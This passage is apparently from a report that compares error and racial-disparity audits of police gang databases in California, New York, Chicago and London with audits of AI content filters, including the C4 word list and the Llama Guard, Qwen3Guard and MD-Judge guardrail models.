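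Vague rules also make it hard to tell an error from a disagreement over definitions. In 9 of the 29 unsupported arrest entries, the auditor found no arrest, which is an error under any definition. In the other 20, police had arrested the person for something common, such as drug possession or a probation violation. CalGang's policy never defined which offences were "consistent with usual gang activity", so the auditor used a list from the state's penal code. Sonoma argued that many other crimes can be gang-related, and that possession of ammunition by a gang member is a gang crime. The auditor pointed out that this assumes the person is a gang member, which is what the entry was supposed to help establish.

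Under Sonoma's broader reading, some or all of those 20 entries would count as supported. If all of them did, the overall error rate would fall from 23% to 20%, though the list itself would be unchanged. An auditor of a safety filter faces the same problem when a category is defined only as "offensive content". Two reviewers can disagree about whether a flag is a classifier error because the definition is too vague to decide it. Reporting such disputed items separately is more informative than counting them as either correct or wrong.

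### New rules and expiring records

California changed the oversight and the rules after the audit. A 2017 law, the Fair and Accurate Gang Database Act, made the state's Department of Justice responsible for CalGang from January 2018. The law also required the department to write regulations, which it adopted in October 2020, and to publish figures every year. According to the department, adults' records now expire after five years and minors' after three, unless further police contact shows that the person still meets the criteria. In 2015 the limit was five years for everyone.

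The regulations also narrowed the reference set. The California Code of Regulations (title 11, section 752.2) bars anyone under 13 from the database. It also requires reasonable suspicion that a person actively participates in a gang while knowing of its pattern of crime, or willfully assists its members' felonies. Meeting the listed criteria is not enough by itself. CalGang's managers had already adopted federal rules that called for reasonable suspicion, but agencies had often treated two criteria as sufficient. If officers follow the new rule, they can no longer add a teenager to the database just because they saw the teenager in gang dress in a gang area.

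Audits now cover both individual records and gangs. Of the 750 individual records in the California Department of Justice's 2024 audit, 15 failed and 7 expired before the audit was complete. Of the 675 gangs, 154 failed and 60 were still pending. The table leaves out the expired and pending cases and adds results from the 2022 and 2023 reports.

| Year to 30 September | Individual records that failed | Gangs that failed |
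|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 of 349 (3%) | 68 of 362 (19%) |
| 2023 | 15 of 668 (2%) | 211 of 950 (22%) |
| 2024 | 15 of 743 (2%) | 154 of 615 (25%) |

In 2025, 20 individual records and 117 gangs failed their audits. Gangs have failed far more often than individual records, as they did in 2016, and an auditor who checked only individuals would have missed most of the failures. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because since 2022 the department's audits of individuals have covered only entries made under the new regulations, with agencies vouching for their own older ones, while gang audits also cover older designations. Under the California Code of Regulations (title 11, section 755.8), gang audits must establish that there is still enough reasonable suspicion to keep the gang listed. A gang can fail because it has broken up since police entered it, so a failure rate of 25% does not mean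 that a quarter of the gangs were wrongly listed from the start.

The older and newer audits also differ too much to compare 13% directly with 2%. The auditor chose four agencies and checked entries from several years of lax practice, whereas the department checks recent entries under stricter rules. Individual records are probably better documented than they were, but how much better is uncertain.

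### Racial composition before and after

The auditor counted 150,432 people in CalGang in November 2015. By September 2025, the California Department of Justice counted 9,948 records, a fall of 93%. The 2015 numbers for each group below are estimates from published percentages.

| | November 2015 | Share | September 2025 | Share | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 97,700 | 64.9% | 7,091 | 71.3% | 93% |
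| Black | 30,900 | 20.5% | 2,077 | 20.9% | 93% |
| White | 12,300 | 8.2% | 599 | 6.0% | 95% |
| Other or not recorded | 9,600 | 6.4% | 181 | 1.8% | 98% |

The Black share hardly changed between these two dates, though it was higher in 2022, at 22.6%. The 2024 report doesn't give a reliable share, because the groups in its race chart add up to 1,001 more than the total number of records. Black people make up roughly 6% of California's population, so they were heavily over-represented in both years.

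Part of the rise in the Hispanic share comes from better record-keeping. In 2015 agencies had recorded no race for 3.5% of people statewide and 46% in San Francisco. By 2025 the statewide figure was 1%. Among people whose race was recorded, the Hispanic share rose from 67.3% to 72.0%, a smaller increase than the one in the table.

As with flag rates, whether the disparity persisted depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. CalGang listed 2.5 Black people for every white person in 2015 and 3.5 in 2025, so the disparity grew by this ratio. But it listed about 28,800 fewer Black people in 2025. If every group's chance of being listed falls by about 93%, the gap between groups in percentage points falls by the same proportion. For anyone worried about how many people a bad list harms, this is a large improvement, even though the list's racial make-up looks similar.

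### Did removing errors leave the disparity in place?

These figures don't rule out errors as the cause of the racial disparity, even though the racial shares barely moved as the database shrank. The main reason is that, at least in the years with detailed figures, most records were removed for reasons other than error correction. CalGang is therefore not strong evidence that correcting mistakes does little for a list with broad criteria.

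Between September 2022 and September 2025, agencies added 5,538 records and 19,530 expired. Those changes alone would have reduced the database from 24,031 records to 10,039, and the actual total was 9,948. All other removals, including those after failed audits and successful requests, account for a net difference of only about 90 records. The published totals do not balance exactly in every year, but expiry accounts for nearly all of the decline. Expiry was also the main way records left the database before the reform. In 2014, 34,738 records expired and agencies deleted 199 by hand.

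Expiry removes people who have had no new qualifying contact with police, whether or not their original entry was correct. A wrongly listed person can therefore stay on the list if officers keep stopping them, and a correctly listed person can drop off after moving away. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, records from those neighbourhoods will tend to last longer. The entries that remain in CalGang are therefore a poor stand-in for a list with only the errors removed.

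The database also shrank because agencies entered fewer people. They added 17,607 in 2014 and 1,982 in the year to September 2025, and the number had been falling since 2010, long before the new rules. Some of this decline reflects police choices unrelated to accuracy. When the 2014 law on notifying parents took effect, the number of minors added fell by 48% in a year, and Sonoma and Santa Clara stopped adding minors. Sonoma's reasons included the paperwork and an expectation that parents would refuse to believe their children were in gangs.

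The set of participating agencies also changed. The California Department of Justice reported that agencies in the San Jose region left in 2022, and that the police departments of Anaheim, Garden Grove and Oceanside had also withdrawn. Others stayed, including Santa Ana, whose *CalGang System User Agency Agreement* (2025) dates from October 2025. Because the racial makeup of entries differs widely between counties, departures alone can shift the statewide shares. In 2015, Black people made up 30% of those entered by Los Angeles County agencies but only 2% of those entered in Santa Clara County. Removing Santa Clara's entries from the 2015 database would have raised the Black share from 20.5% to 21.2%, while removing Los Angeles County's instead would have lowered it to 13.5%. Either removal would have changed the share more than it actually changed over the decade, without correcting any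 errors.

Some old entries also remain. Agencies added at most 6,539 of the current records after September 2021, so at least about 3,400 are older, and the California Department of Justice confirms that some predate the new regulations. The Hispanic share of California's population also grew over the decade while the white share shrank, which could explain part of the similar shift in CalGang.

The 2016 audit gives a better way to judge how much errors could matter. Suppose 13% of all entries were unsupported, and that Black people's entries were twice as likely to be unsupported as everyone else's. Removing the unsupported entries would then lower the Black share from 20.5% to 18.5%. Even if all of them belonged to Black people, which is very unlikely, the share would still be 8.6%, above the Black share of the population. So at the error rate the auditor found, unsupported entries could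 explain some of the disparity but not all of it. A much higher rate could change this conclusion, and the calculation does not account for any people whose gang should never have been listed.

A proper test would use one fixed set of records. Reviewers would check every entry against its source documents, record the person's race, and compare the racial shares before and after removing the unsupported entries. Outsiders cannot do this from the existing reports because neither the auditor nor the department has published failures by race. The test would also show only how much errors contribute to the disparity. The rest could come from broad criteria or from real differences in gang membership, which is also the dispute over databases in other cities. To distinguish between these explanations, reviewers would need evidence of membership that does not depend on the list.

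## Broad rules or real differences: New York, Chicago and London

Unsupported entries could explain only part of the racial imbalance in California's gang database, given the error rate that auditors found there. Four other things could explain the rest. The written criteria may be broad enough to catch people who belong to no gang. Police may look for gang members mainly in certain neighbourhoods. The database may cover only certain kinds of criminal group. Or rates of gang membership may really differ between racial groups. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and an auditor could test each one.

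| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Broad criteria | The imbalance shrinks when reviewers keep only people with strong evidence of membership |
| Uneven police attention | Equally thorough searches elsewhere find members whom police had missed |
| Narrow eligibility | The imbalance shrinks when the same rules cover other kinds of criminal group |
| Real differences | The imbalance also appears in evidence that does not come from the police |

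In the formula for splitting a gap in flag rates, real differences count as the underlying difference, and broad criteria and narrow eligibility are both part of the definition effect. Uneven attention is a form of error, because police miss people who meet the criteria.

### New York's entry rules

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) began using its Criminal Group Database in 2013. Any of the department's roughly 33,000 uniformed officers can search for a name and see which gang, if any, the database links to that person. *An Investigation into NYPD's Criminal Group Database* (New York City Department of Investigation, Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD, 2023) describes two ways a person could be added to the database until October 2023.

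Option A required one strong-sounding piece of evidence. Either the person had admitted membership, to an officer or on their own social media account, or two independent sources had identified them as a member during an investigation. Option B required two of six signs:

- frequent presence at a known gang location
- possession of gang-related documents
- association with known members
- social media posts with known members while holding gang paraphernalia
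- gang scars or tattoos
- frequent use of gang colours and hand signs

Admitting gang membership was the most common reason for being in the database, cited for 10,326 of the 16,141 people listed in December 2022. NYPD policy called for a clear statement of membership, but officers sometimes counted certain emojis, or a photograph with known gang members, as an admission. So someone could enter the database under Option A on weaker evidence than Option B required.

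Option B had its own weakness, because one fact could count twice. A photograph of a hand sign posted online could meet both the hand-sign and the social media criteria. Officers also tended to cite gang locations and known associates together (correlation 0.78). Some had recorded entire public housing developments as gang locations, and two children were in the database partly because they frequented the developments where they lived. An NYPD representative told investigators that writing "Happy Birthday" on a gang member's Facebook page could make someone a known associate. A teenager could thus meet both criteria by living in public housing and wishing a neighbour in a gang happy birthday on Facebook.

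### What the files contained

Investigators examined the files of 494 people whom police added between 2018 and 2022. Of the 136 entries that relied at least partly on two independent sources, 10 named no source and 27 named only one, so 27%, as recorded, broke the written rule. Fewer than a third of the forms that cited known associates gave enough detail to support the claim. When officers cited a tattoo or scar, most forms did not describe it. In about a tenth of the files, one officer filled several of the roles that were supposed to check each other.

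These figures do not show what share of people police listed wrongly. Many people qualified on more than one ground, and the New York City Department of Investigation, unlike California's auditor, did not publish a count of those who would have failed on every ground. As in California, a badly documented entry may still be correct.

### Removing the weaker criteria

The same investigation gives the race of the people who entered by each route, which allows a rough test of the broad-criteria explanation. The percentages below are calculated from its counts.

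| Route | People | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A only | 7,104 | 64.4% | 34.4% | 0.8% |
| Option B only | 1,933 | 71.1% | 27.9% | 0.5% |
| Both | 7,104 | 74.2% | 24.6% | 0.6% |
| All | 16,141 | 69.5% | 29.3% | 0.6% |

Removing everyone who qualified only under Option B would have shortened the list by 12% and lowered the Black share from 69.5% to 69.3%. Keeping only people who entered under Option A alone would have lowered the Black share to 64.4% and raised the Hispanic share by about as much. Black and Hispanic people together make up 99% of the list either way.

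So Option B was not the main source of the imbalance. This is weaker evidence against broad criteria in general being the main source, because Option A was broad too. A better test would keep only people who had told an officer that they belonged to a gang, but the forms did not require officers to record whether an admission was spoken or posted. Even that test would not correct for uneven police attention, since people can only admit membership to an officer who questions them.

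The NYPD dropped Option B in October 2023. The New York City Department of Investigation's *Update on NYPD's Implementation of DOI's 2023 Criminal Group Database Recommendations* (2025) examined 148 people added under the new rules. Police had added 97 of them based solely on social media posts, 13 on an admission in an interview, 31 on the word of two sources, and 7 on a mix of posts and sources. The paperwork had improved, and officers now attached images of the posts.

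The entries based on two sources remained weak. In 19 of the 31, the officers appeared to have copied text, and one officer had pasted in the wrong person's name. Four entries counted the nominating officer as one of the two independent sources. The sources were often other officers, who said only that they knew from their work that the person was a gang member. Such an entry can satisfy the rule but give a reviewer nothing to check. The new criteria are narrower on paper, but they still depend heavily on how officers interpret a post or what their colleagues believe.

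### From 34,000 names to 8,563

The database has shrunk by about three quarters since it began.

| Date | Names | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch in 2013 | about 34,000 | | | |
| June 2018 | nearly 17,000 | | | |
| December 2022 | 16,141 | 69.5% | 29.3% | 0.6% |
| June 2024 | 13,989 | 70.5% | 28.2% | 0.6% |
| October 2025 | 8,563 | | | |

Much of the latest fall came from clearing a backlog. Police are supposed to review adults' entries every three years and minors' every two. In September 2025 the NYPD found 3,846 entries that had not been queued for review when they were due. It removed 3,478 and kept 368. If nothing else changed at the time, the list had held about 12,000 names, so the overdue reviews cut it by more than a quarter.

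Like expiry in California, these removals don't show that the original entries were wrong. Under the 2023 rules, people stay on the list if police have arrested them for a violent crime, a weapons offense or a crime that furthered the gang's activities, or if they are in custody, on parole or on probation. Reviewers had previously kept people on the list more readily. In the Inspector General's sample, police kept 195 of the 232 people they reviewed before October 2023 (84%), including 21 because their social media accounts were still active. They kept 86 of the 146 people reviewed afterwards (59%).

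The backlog could still help explain the racial imbalance. If the NYPD published the race of the 3,478 people it removed and the 368 it kept, outsiders could see how much outdated entries had contributed. The racial figures in the 2025 update stop at June 2024, before the clear-out.

An earlier review might have found these entries sooner. In 2023 the Inspector General recommended that police recheck every entry within a year, but the NYPD (2023) refused, saying it already reviewed entries periodically. It accepted 11 of the 17 recommendations and rejected four others, including an appeals process for minors. After the 2025 update, the NYPD (2026) accepted all 13 new recommendations. It agreed that neither of the two independent sources can be the nominating officer, and that it would publish how many entries it adds, renews and removes each year. The recommendation on yearly counts does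 not mention race, so police could follow it fully without helping to settle this question. The New York City Department of Investigation's *Twelfth Annual Report* (2026) defers assessment of the 13 changes to the 2027 report.

### Which groups count as gangs

The NYPD told investigators that the database is its only central list of criminal groups, and that it focuses on violent street gangs. That choice affects the racial make-up of the database before an officer considers any individual. If police decided that a violent motorcycle club was not a street gang, for example, its members could announce their membership online without meeting the criteria, because the club would not be a listed group. If most of them were white, the database would contain fewer white people than it would if the same rules covered every violent group.

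A list's purpose can justify keeping it narrow. If the aim is to prevent shootings, police can reasonably leave out a group of fraudsters, but not a group that shoots people. An auditor checking eligibility therefore needs the stated purpose, the groups on the list, and comparable groups that police left off. The two New York investigations concentrated on how police list people and provide little evidence on how they choose groups. A content filter raises the same problem if its list of banned organisations covers some violent movements but omits others.

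### Which population to compare with

The NYPD says the list reflects who belongs to gangs in New York. It attributed about 52% of the city's shootings in 2021 and 45% in 2022 to gangs, and gave investigators figures showing that most perpetrators and victims of violent street crime are Black or Hispanic. Critics see the list's racial make-up as a sign of bias in the criteria, in the neighbourhoods that police target, or in officers' judgements about individuals. Much of this dispute depends on the benchmark population, the group whose racial make-up an auditor compares with that of the list.

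City residents are the simplest benchmark. Roughly a fifth of New Yorkers are Black, a little under 30% are Hispanic, and about 31% are non-Hispanic white. Black people's share of the list is therefore about three and a half times their share of the city. Hispanic people's share of the list is close to their share of residents, but they are about 50 times as likely as white residents to be on it. Whether they look over-represented depends on whether they are compared with the whole city or with white residents.

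Residents are a poor stand-in for people at risk of joining a gang, since 98% of those on the list are male and few are over 42. Comparing people on the list with young men from the same neighbourhoods would be fairer in this respect. But if police focused on those neighbourhoods partly because of who lives there, this comparison would hide that choice.

Using arrests as the benchmark brings it closer to crime but makes it depend more on the police. In 2018 the NYPD's chief of detectives, Dermot Shea, testified that police had arrested 90% of the people on the list for at least one felony and half of them for robbery. This is good evidence that most people on the list had a police history. It is weaker evidence of gang membership, because an arrest is not a conviction and most crimes don't require a gang. New arrests were also a common reason for keeping people on the list, which partly explains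 the high arrest rate among those who remained. Convictions are a stricter standard, since a court has to accept a plea or find guilt, but they still depend on the police because almost all of them begin with an arrest.

Shooting victims are a benchmark that depends less on police discretion, because hospitals usually learn of gunshot wounds regardless of where officers patrol. In the NYPD's yearly figures, more than nine in ten shooting victims are typically Black or Hispanic. This supports the police case, since exposure to gun violence clearly differs between groups and victims resemble the people on the list much more closely than residents do. The comparison is still indirect, because many victims belong to no gang and many gang members are never shot.

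The racial make-up of a gang list could match a benchmark perfectly even if the list named the wrong people. If police filled it by picking young men at random in the neighbourhoods with the most shootings, its racial make-up would resemble that of the victims, but most of the men on it would not belong to a gang. So auditors still have to check individual entries. To test whether gang membership really differs between racial groups, they also need evidence gathered without police help, such as anonymous surveys, though respondents may lie or disagree about what a gang is.

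### Harm, usefulness and the case for abolition

The Inspector General found no evidence that being in the database had harmed anyone, and the NYPD cited this finding approvingly in its 2023 reply. The finding is weak evidence that the database is harmless. As the New York City Department of Investigation explained, police also keep gang information elsewhere, so a bad outcome may follow from the same suspicion without the database causing it. People also can hardly report harm from the database if they don't know they are in it. The NYPD did not tell people they were listed, and by August 2022 it had denied all 423 of the Legal Aid Society's appeals for such information.

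One listed person spent more than 18 months in jail after a mass arrest, then pleaded guilty to a marijuana charge after most of the more serious charges had fallen away. The person blamed the database. Prosecutors said they do not base charges on it, and investigators did not determine who was right. A proper study would follow listed people over time and separate the effect of being listed from that of earlier convictions and the rest of their history. The Inspector General considered such a study beyond the investigation's scope, but found that fear of the database had damaged trust in the police.

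The benefits are also hard to establish. The NYPD says the database preserves knowledge that would otherwise leave with retiring officers, and helps police anticipate retaliation. If someone shoots a member of one gang, for example, officers can increase patrols where that gang's rivals might be the next targets. The NYPD also says it does not share entries with employers, landlords or immigration authorities. These are plausible benefits and real safeguards, but prosecutors told the Inspector General that the database was of limited use to them, and some doubted it was up to date. By October 2025 the NYPD had not published its promised statement on how the database contributes to public safety.

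Advocacy groups want New York to abolish the database, which they regard as a continuation of the stop-and-frisk tactics that a federal court found unconstitutional in 2013. City council members introduced a bill to abolish it in 2022. If bias enters when officers decide whom to question and whose posts to read, better forms and faster reviews will not remove it, which is a serious argument against relying on reform alone.

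Abolishing an official gang list, however, would leave the same suspicions in precinct files, which have fewer rules. In 2018 Portland's city auditor found that police kept a second, undisclosed gang list without the safeguards a court had required for the public one. A ban therefore helps only if it also covers unofficial lists.

### Chicago: similar rules, similar lists

Chicago's Inspector General published a review of the city's gang database in April 2019. According to a summary by the New York City Department of Investigation, more than 95% of the people listed were Black or Hispanic, supervisors did little to review entries, and there were concerns about accuracy and data sharing. The police promised a replacement but kept using the old database. A lawsuit ended in September 2020 with commitments to tighten the entry rules, let people find out whether they were listed, and provide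 an appeals process. The police had not met these commitments by winter 2022, and in September 2023 the city's civilian oversight commission voted to end the database.

The similarity between Chicago's and New York's results is weak evidence of real differences, because the two police forces did not reach them independently. When New York's investigators compared the policies of 37 law enforcement agencies, they found that those with published criteria generally relied on the same signs, such as clothing, places, associates and admissions. The two police forces' lists could therefore share the same bias, as could two filters trained on similar labels.

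### London: comparing the list with crime and victims

London's Metropolitan Police created the Gangs Matrix after the 2011 riots to score people by their risk of gang violence. In a November 2018 enforcement notice, the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, found serious breaches of data protection law. One problem was that the Matrix did not clearly distinguish victims of gang crime from offenders. An accurate entry for a victim could still lead police or other agencies to treat that person as a threat.

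The following month, a review by the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime compared young Black men's presence on the Matrix with their likelihood of offending and of being victims, a more useful benchmark than London's population. It concluded that their presence was disproportionate to both. If these benchmarks were sound, real differences in crime could not fully explain the imbalance.

Both benchmarks could be wrong, in opposite directions. If police record offences by young Black men more readily than the same offences by others, the offending benchmark is too high for that group, and the excess on the Matrix is larger than it appears. If young Black men report a smaller share of the attacks on them than other victims do, the victim benchmark is too low, and the excess is smaller than it appears. Neither benchmark measures gang membership, so a critic could also argue that gangs account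 for a different share of violence in different groups.

The Metropolitan Police accepted in a 2022 legal settlement that the way it had run the Matrix was unlawful. In February 2024 it replaced the Matrix with the Violence Harm Assessment, which selects people based on violence that police link them to, rather than gang association. Applying both sets of criteria to the same people and records would show how much of the imbalance came from the gang criteria.

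### The order of an audit

These cases support a particular order of work, because a mistake at one stage can look like a real difference at the next.

1. **Entries.** Reviewers compare a random sample of entries with the written rules, including the rules on expiry, and record each person's race along with the result.
2. **Criteria.** They apply narrower rules to the same records and see whether the racial shares change. In New York, this would mean separating spoken admissions from emojis, and sources who gave reasons from those who did not.
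3. **Eligibility.** They identify groups that fit the list's stated purpose but are missing from it, then apply the same rules to those groups' members. They also need to look for unlisted people in places that police rarely search, since the list's own records cannot reveal whom police never considered.
4. **Comparison population.** Only then do they compare the list with outside benchmarks. They should use several, include at least one that does not depend on police decisions, and explain which way each is likely to be wrong.

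An auditor of a safety filter can follow the same order by checking flags against the policy, testing a narrower policy on the same posts, looking for harmful content the policy leaves out, and then comparing groups by an outside standard.

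## Word lists and harm categories in AI filters

A blocklist can hardly misapply its rule, unlike police officers adding names to a gang database. Its flag rate f therefore equals r in every group, and any gap between groups must be a definition effect, an underlying difference, or both.

### The word list used to clean C4

The best-documented case is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a collection of web pages that Raffel and colleagues introduced in 2020 and used to train the language model T5. To keep out hateful, obscene and sexual text, they dropped every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words. The list, which includes "porn" and "sex" as well as slurs, was originally made to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words as people typed.

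In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined what the word list removed. They compared C4 with a version made without the list and used a model trained on 60 million tweets to estimate each page's dialect.

| Most likely dialect | Pages the list removed | Share of the pages left in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
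| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The gap between African American and White-aligned English is about 36 points, and none of it is classifier error. The researchers did not check how many of the removed pages in each dialect were harmless, so we can't break the gap down further. Part of it may also come from how they identified dialect. The word list contains a slur that Black speakers have reclaimed, and any page with that word was removed. If the word also led the dialect model to classify pages as African American English, the removal rate for other pages in the dialect could be much lower than 42%.

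Based on the figures in the table, African American English would have made up only about 0.11% of C4's pages even without the list, so the list is also not the main reason C4 contains so little of it.

The evidence of harmless removals is better for sexual orientation. Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 kinds of identity mention and found that words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual" were the most strongly associated with removal. When they read a random sample of 50 removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and "gay", 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual. Those removals are a definition effect, but most of the sample was offensive or sexual, so the high removal rate for these words partly reflects the kinds of pages they appear on.

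The researchers also sorted 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others covered medicine, law, religion and infant care, though some contained hate speech.

Dodge and colleagues advised against using blocklists to build training data from the web, and some later developers have filtered differently. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a first filtering step that checks only web addresses, using a list of 4.6 million banned domains and a score for suspicious words in the address. This step would not remove an article on same-sex marriage just because its text contains "sex". But wrongly listing a domain removes every page on that site, so the domain list needs auditing too.

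### Seven systems judging the same sentences

Five years after the C4 study, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues tested the same word list alongside newer systems in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. They took sentences from 102,727 English documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and identified those that mention people's gender or region of origin. They ran four training-data filters on them: the C4 list, a list of slurs called Hatebase, and two trained classifiers, Dolma's toxicity classifier and HateBERT. They also ran three guardrail models: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which researchers released with a safety benchmark. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each system flagged.

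| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| Hatebase | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

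The C4 list and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans more often than mentions of the comparison groups. Stranisci and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups. Hatebase and the Dolma classifier flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, and Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged mentions of non-binary people (18.9% and 23.8%) less often than mentions of men. The researchers attribute Hatebase's low rate to the lack of transgender-related terms in its list, so it could miss abuse aimed at transgender people.

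Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two systems. It is 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Between the C4 list and the guardrails, kappa was 0.249 for Llama Guard, 0.498 for MD-Judge and 0.504 for Qwen3Guard. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail.

A list of sexual words and a guardrail with a rule against sexual content will often agree even if their makers worked separately, so agreement does not show that the guardrail learned from the list. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), for example, defines that model's sexual category to cover any sexual reference featuring a person, and many sentences containing a listed word would fit.

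The same report does describe one way a guardrail could become sensitive to particular words. Qwen3Guard's developers chose keywords for each harm category, such as "bomb" and "TNT", and had language models write prompts around them. They also paired harmful prompts with similar harmless ones, such as "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake". This pair teaches the model that "make" is harmless, but doesn't show it a harmless use of "bomb". An auditor could test whether a guardrail is reacting to words or to meaning by rewriting flagged sentences without the listed words and checking whether the verdicts change.

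### Sexual vocabulary as a rival explanation

The flag rates in the table are much higher than they would be for ordinary web text. Stranisci and colleagues say they calculated the rates on 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged. That can't be exactly right, because the four filters' rates for cisgender mentions would then add up to at least 100%, and they add up to only 77%. Still, flagged sentences were clearly over-represented. On the 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, the guardrails flagged only between 1.5% and 4.2%.

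Selecting sentences this way can reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose 10,000 sentences mention group A and 10,000 mention group B, and the filters select 1,000 of the first and 100 of the second. A guardrail flags 300 of the 1,000 selected sentences about group A, 50 of the 100 about group B, and no others. Its flag rate among the selected sentences is 30% for group A and 50% for group B. But across all the sentences the rates are 3% and 0.5%, so a sentence about group A is six times as likely to be flagged.

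Sentences that name different groups may also differ in topic. Of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, 99.3% contained a term on the C4 list, most likely a sexual one. Many probably came from pornography or escort advertising, which a guardrail with a rule against sexual content would flag regardless of the group named. Llama Guard's 95.9% rate is therefore weak evidence that the mention of Central Americans itself causes the model to flag a sentence.

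Vocabulary could explain much of the gap for transgender people too. A hypothetical guardrail that ignored which group a sentence mentions, and flagged 88.5% of sentences with a listed word and 1.3% of the rest, would flag 43.6% of cisgender mentions and 68.3% of transgender ones. Those are exactly Qwen3Guard's rates. It would also flag 42.5% of mentions of men and 54.8% of mentions of women, close to Qwen3Guard's 42.1% and 56.5%. But Qwen3Guard follows the list less closely than this (its kappa is 0.504), so vocabulary probably explains only part of the gaps. Reporting flag rates separately for sentences with and without a listed word would show how large that part is.

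### What two annotators would keep

Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the content that filters flagged and 91.3% of the content that guardrails flagged. These figures don't estimate how much of all flagged content people would keep, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose a disproportionate number of sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed. The sample therefore underrepresents sentences that every system flags, which are probably more likely to be harmful.

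The two students gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences (kappa 0.46), which is moderate agreement on a question where people often differ. Their answers can show that some readers disagree with the systems, but two people from similar backgrounds can't represent the groups mentioned in the sentences.

The students' task also differed from the guardrails'. Each guardrail classified a sentence as if a user had typed it to a chatbot, whereas the students weighed the harm of keeping text in a training set against the harm of removing it. Someone could reasonably want a chatbot to refuse to write an escort advertisement and still want a model to learn from such advertisements that this work exists. The students chose to keep 22 sentences because the text made sex workers visible, and to remove 41 because the text treated sex workers as commodities. Their reasons for keeping other sentences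 included practical information (76 sentences) and political viewpoints (54).

### Different developers, different harms

Developers define harm in different ways. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, notes that many organisations still use their own categories, although the industry consortium MLCommons has published a common scheme. According to *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision has 13 categories based on that scheme, including defamation, intellectual property and specialised advice on subjects such as medicine and law. Qwen3Guard has no category for specialised advice but has one for politically sensitive topics. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail with more than 80 types of risk, including political content and animal abuse.

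Categories with similar names can cover different content. *Lost in Localization* (2025) maps the categories of 11 guardrails onto a single scheme, which has two levels of sexual content. It matches Google's "sexually explicit" category only to the more severe level, but Amazon's "sexual" category to both.

These differences affect what gets flagged. Among sentences that no training-data filter had flagged, intellectual property or privacy accounted for 69% of Llama Guard's flags, "representation and toxicity" for 75% of MD-Judge's, and political sensitivity for 23% of Qwen3Guard's. A category can also affect one group more than others without mentioning it. For example, a rule on political content would affect exiled activists more than people who mostly write about cooking.

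The other two guardrails agreed with each other (kappa 0.604) much more than either did with Llama Guard (0.340 and 0.301). Stranisci and colleagues attribute this to Llama Guard's different categories. That is plausible, but Llama Guard also flags less overall and had different training data, so the categories may not be the only cause.

Comparing a flag with the category's written definition helps separate classifier errors from effects of the definition itself. One sentence in the audit explained how doctors scrape rough skin off a wart to examine it. Qwen3Guard labelled it "controversial" under "unethical acts", a category that covers content such as hate speech, harassment and misinformation. Nothing in that definition fits the sentence, so the flag is a classifier error. By contrast, flagging a sex-education page for its sexual references would follow the written definition of sexual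 content.

Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label also makes it possible to see how far benchmarks disagree about harm. In strict mode the model counts controversial items as unsafe, and in loose mode it counts them as safe. Its developers report F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of harmful items caught, on a scale where 100 is perfect. These are the scores of the largest version on three sets of English prompts:

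| Benchmark | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |

The model is the same in both columns. Strict mode scores higher on Aegis because that benchmark's labels count more borderline prompts as harmful, while the other two favor leniency. The developers' headline average of 90.0 across seven benchmarks uses whichever mode scored higher on each. With one mode throughout, the average would be about 86. The lower figure is a better guide because an operator has to choose a mode without knowing which benchmark its users' messages will resemble.

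Anyone who trains a filter on several developers' data must first reconcile their definitions. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes merging nine datasets into 15 categories, one of which combines hate speech with discrimination. The old labels did not transfer cleanly, so three language models relabelled the conversations and human annotators handled those where the models disagreed. Each merger is also a decision about the reference set. Once hate speech and discrimination share a category, an auditor can no longer tell from the category alone which of them a filter over-flags.

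Adding a category does not guarantee that a guardrail will enforce it well. When *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guardrails on rules from Instagram, the guardrails averaged an F1 score of 0.715 out of 1 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. So two filters with the same written rules could protect people very differently.

### Lists of banned organisations

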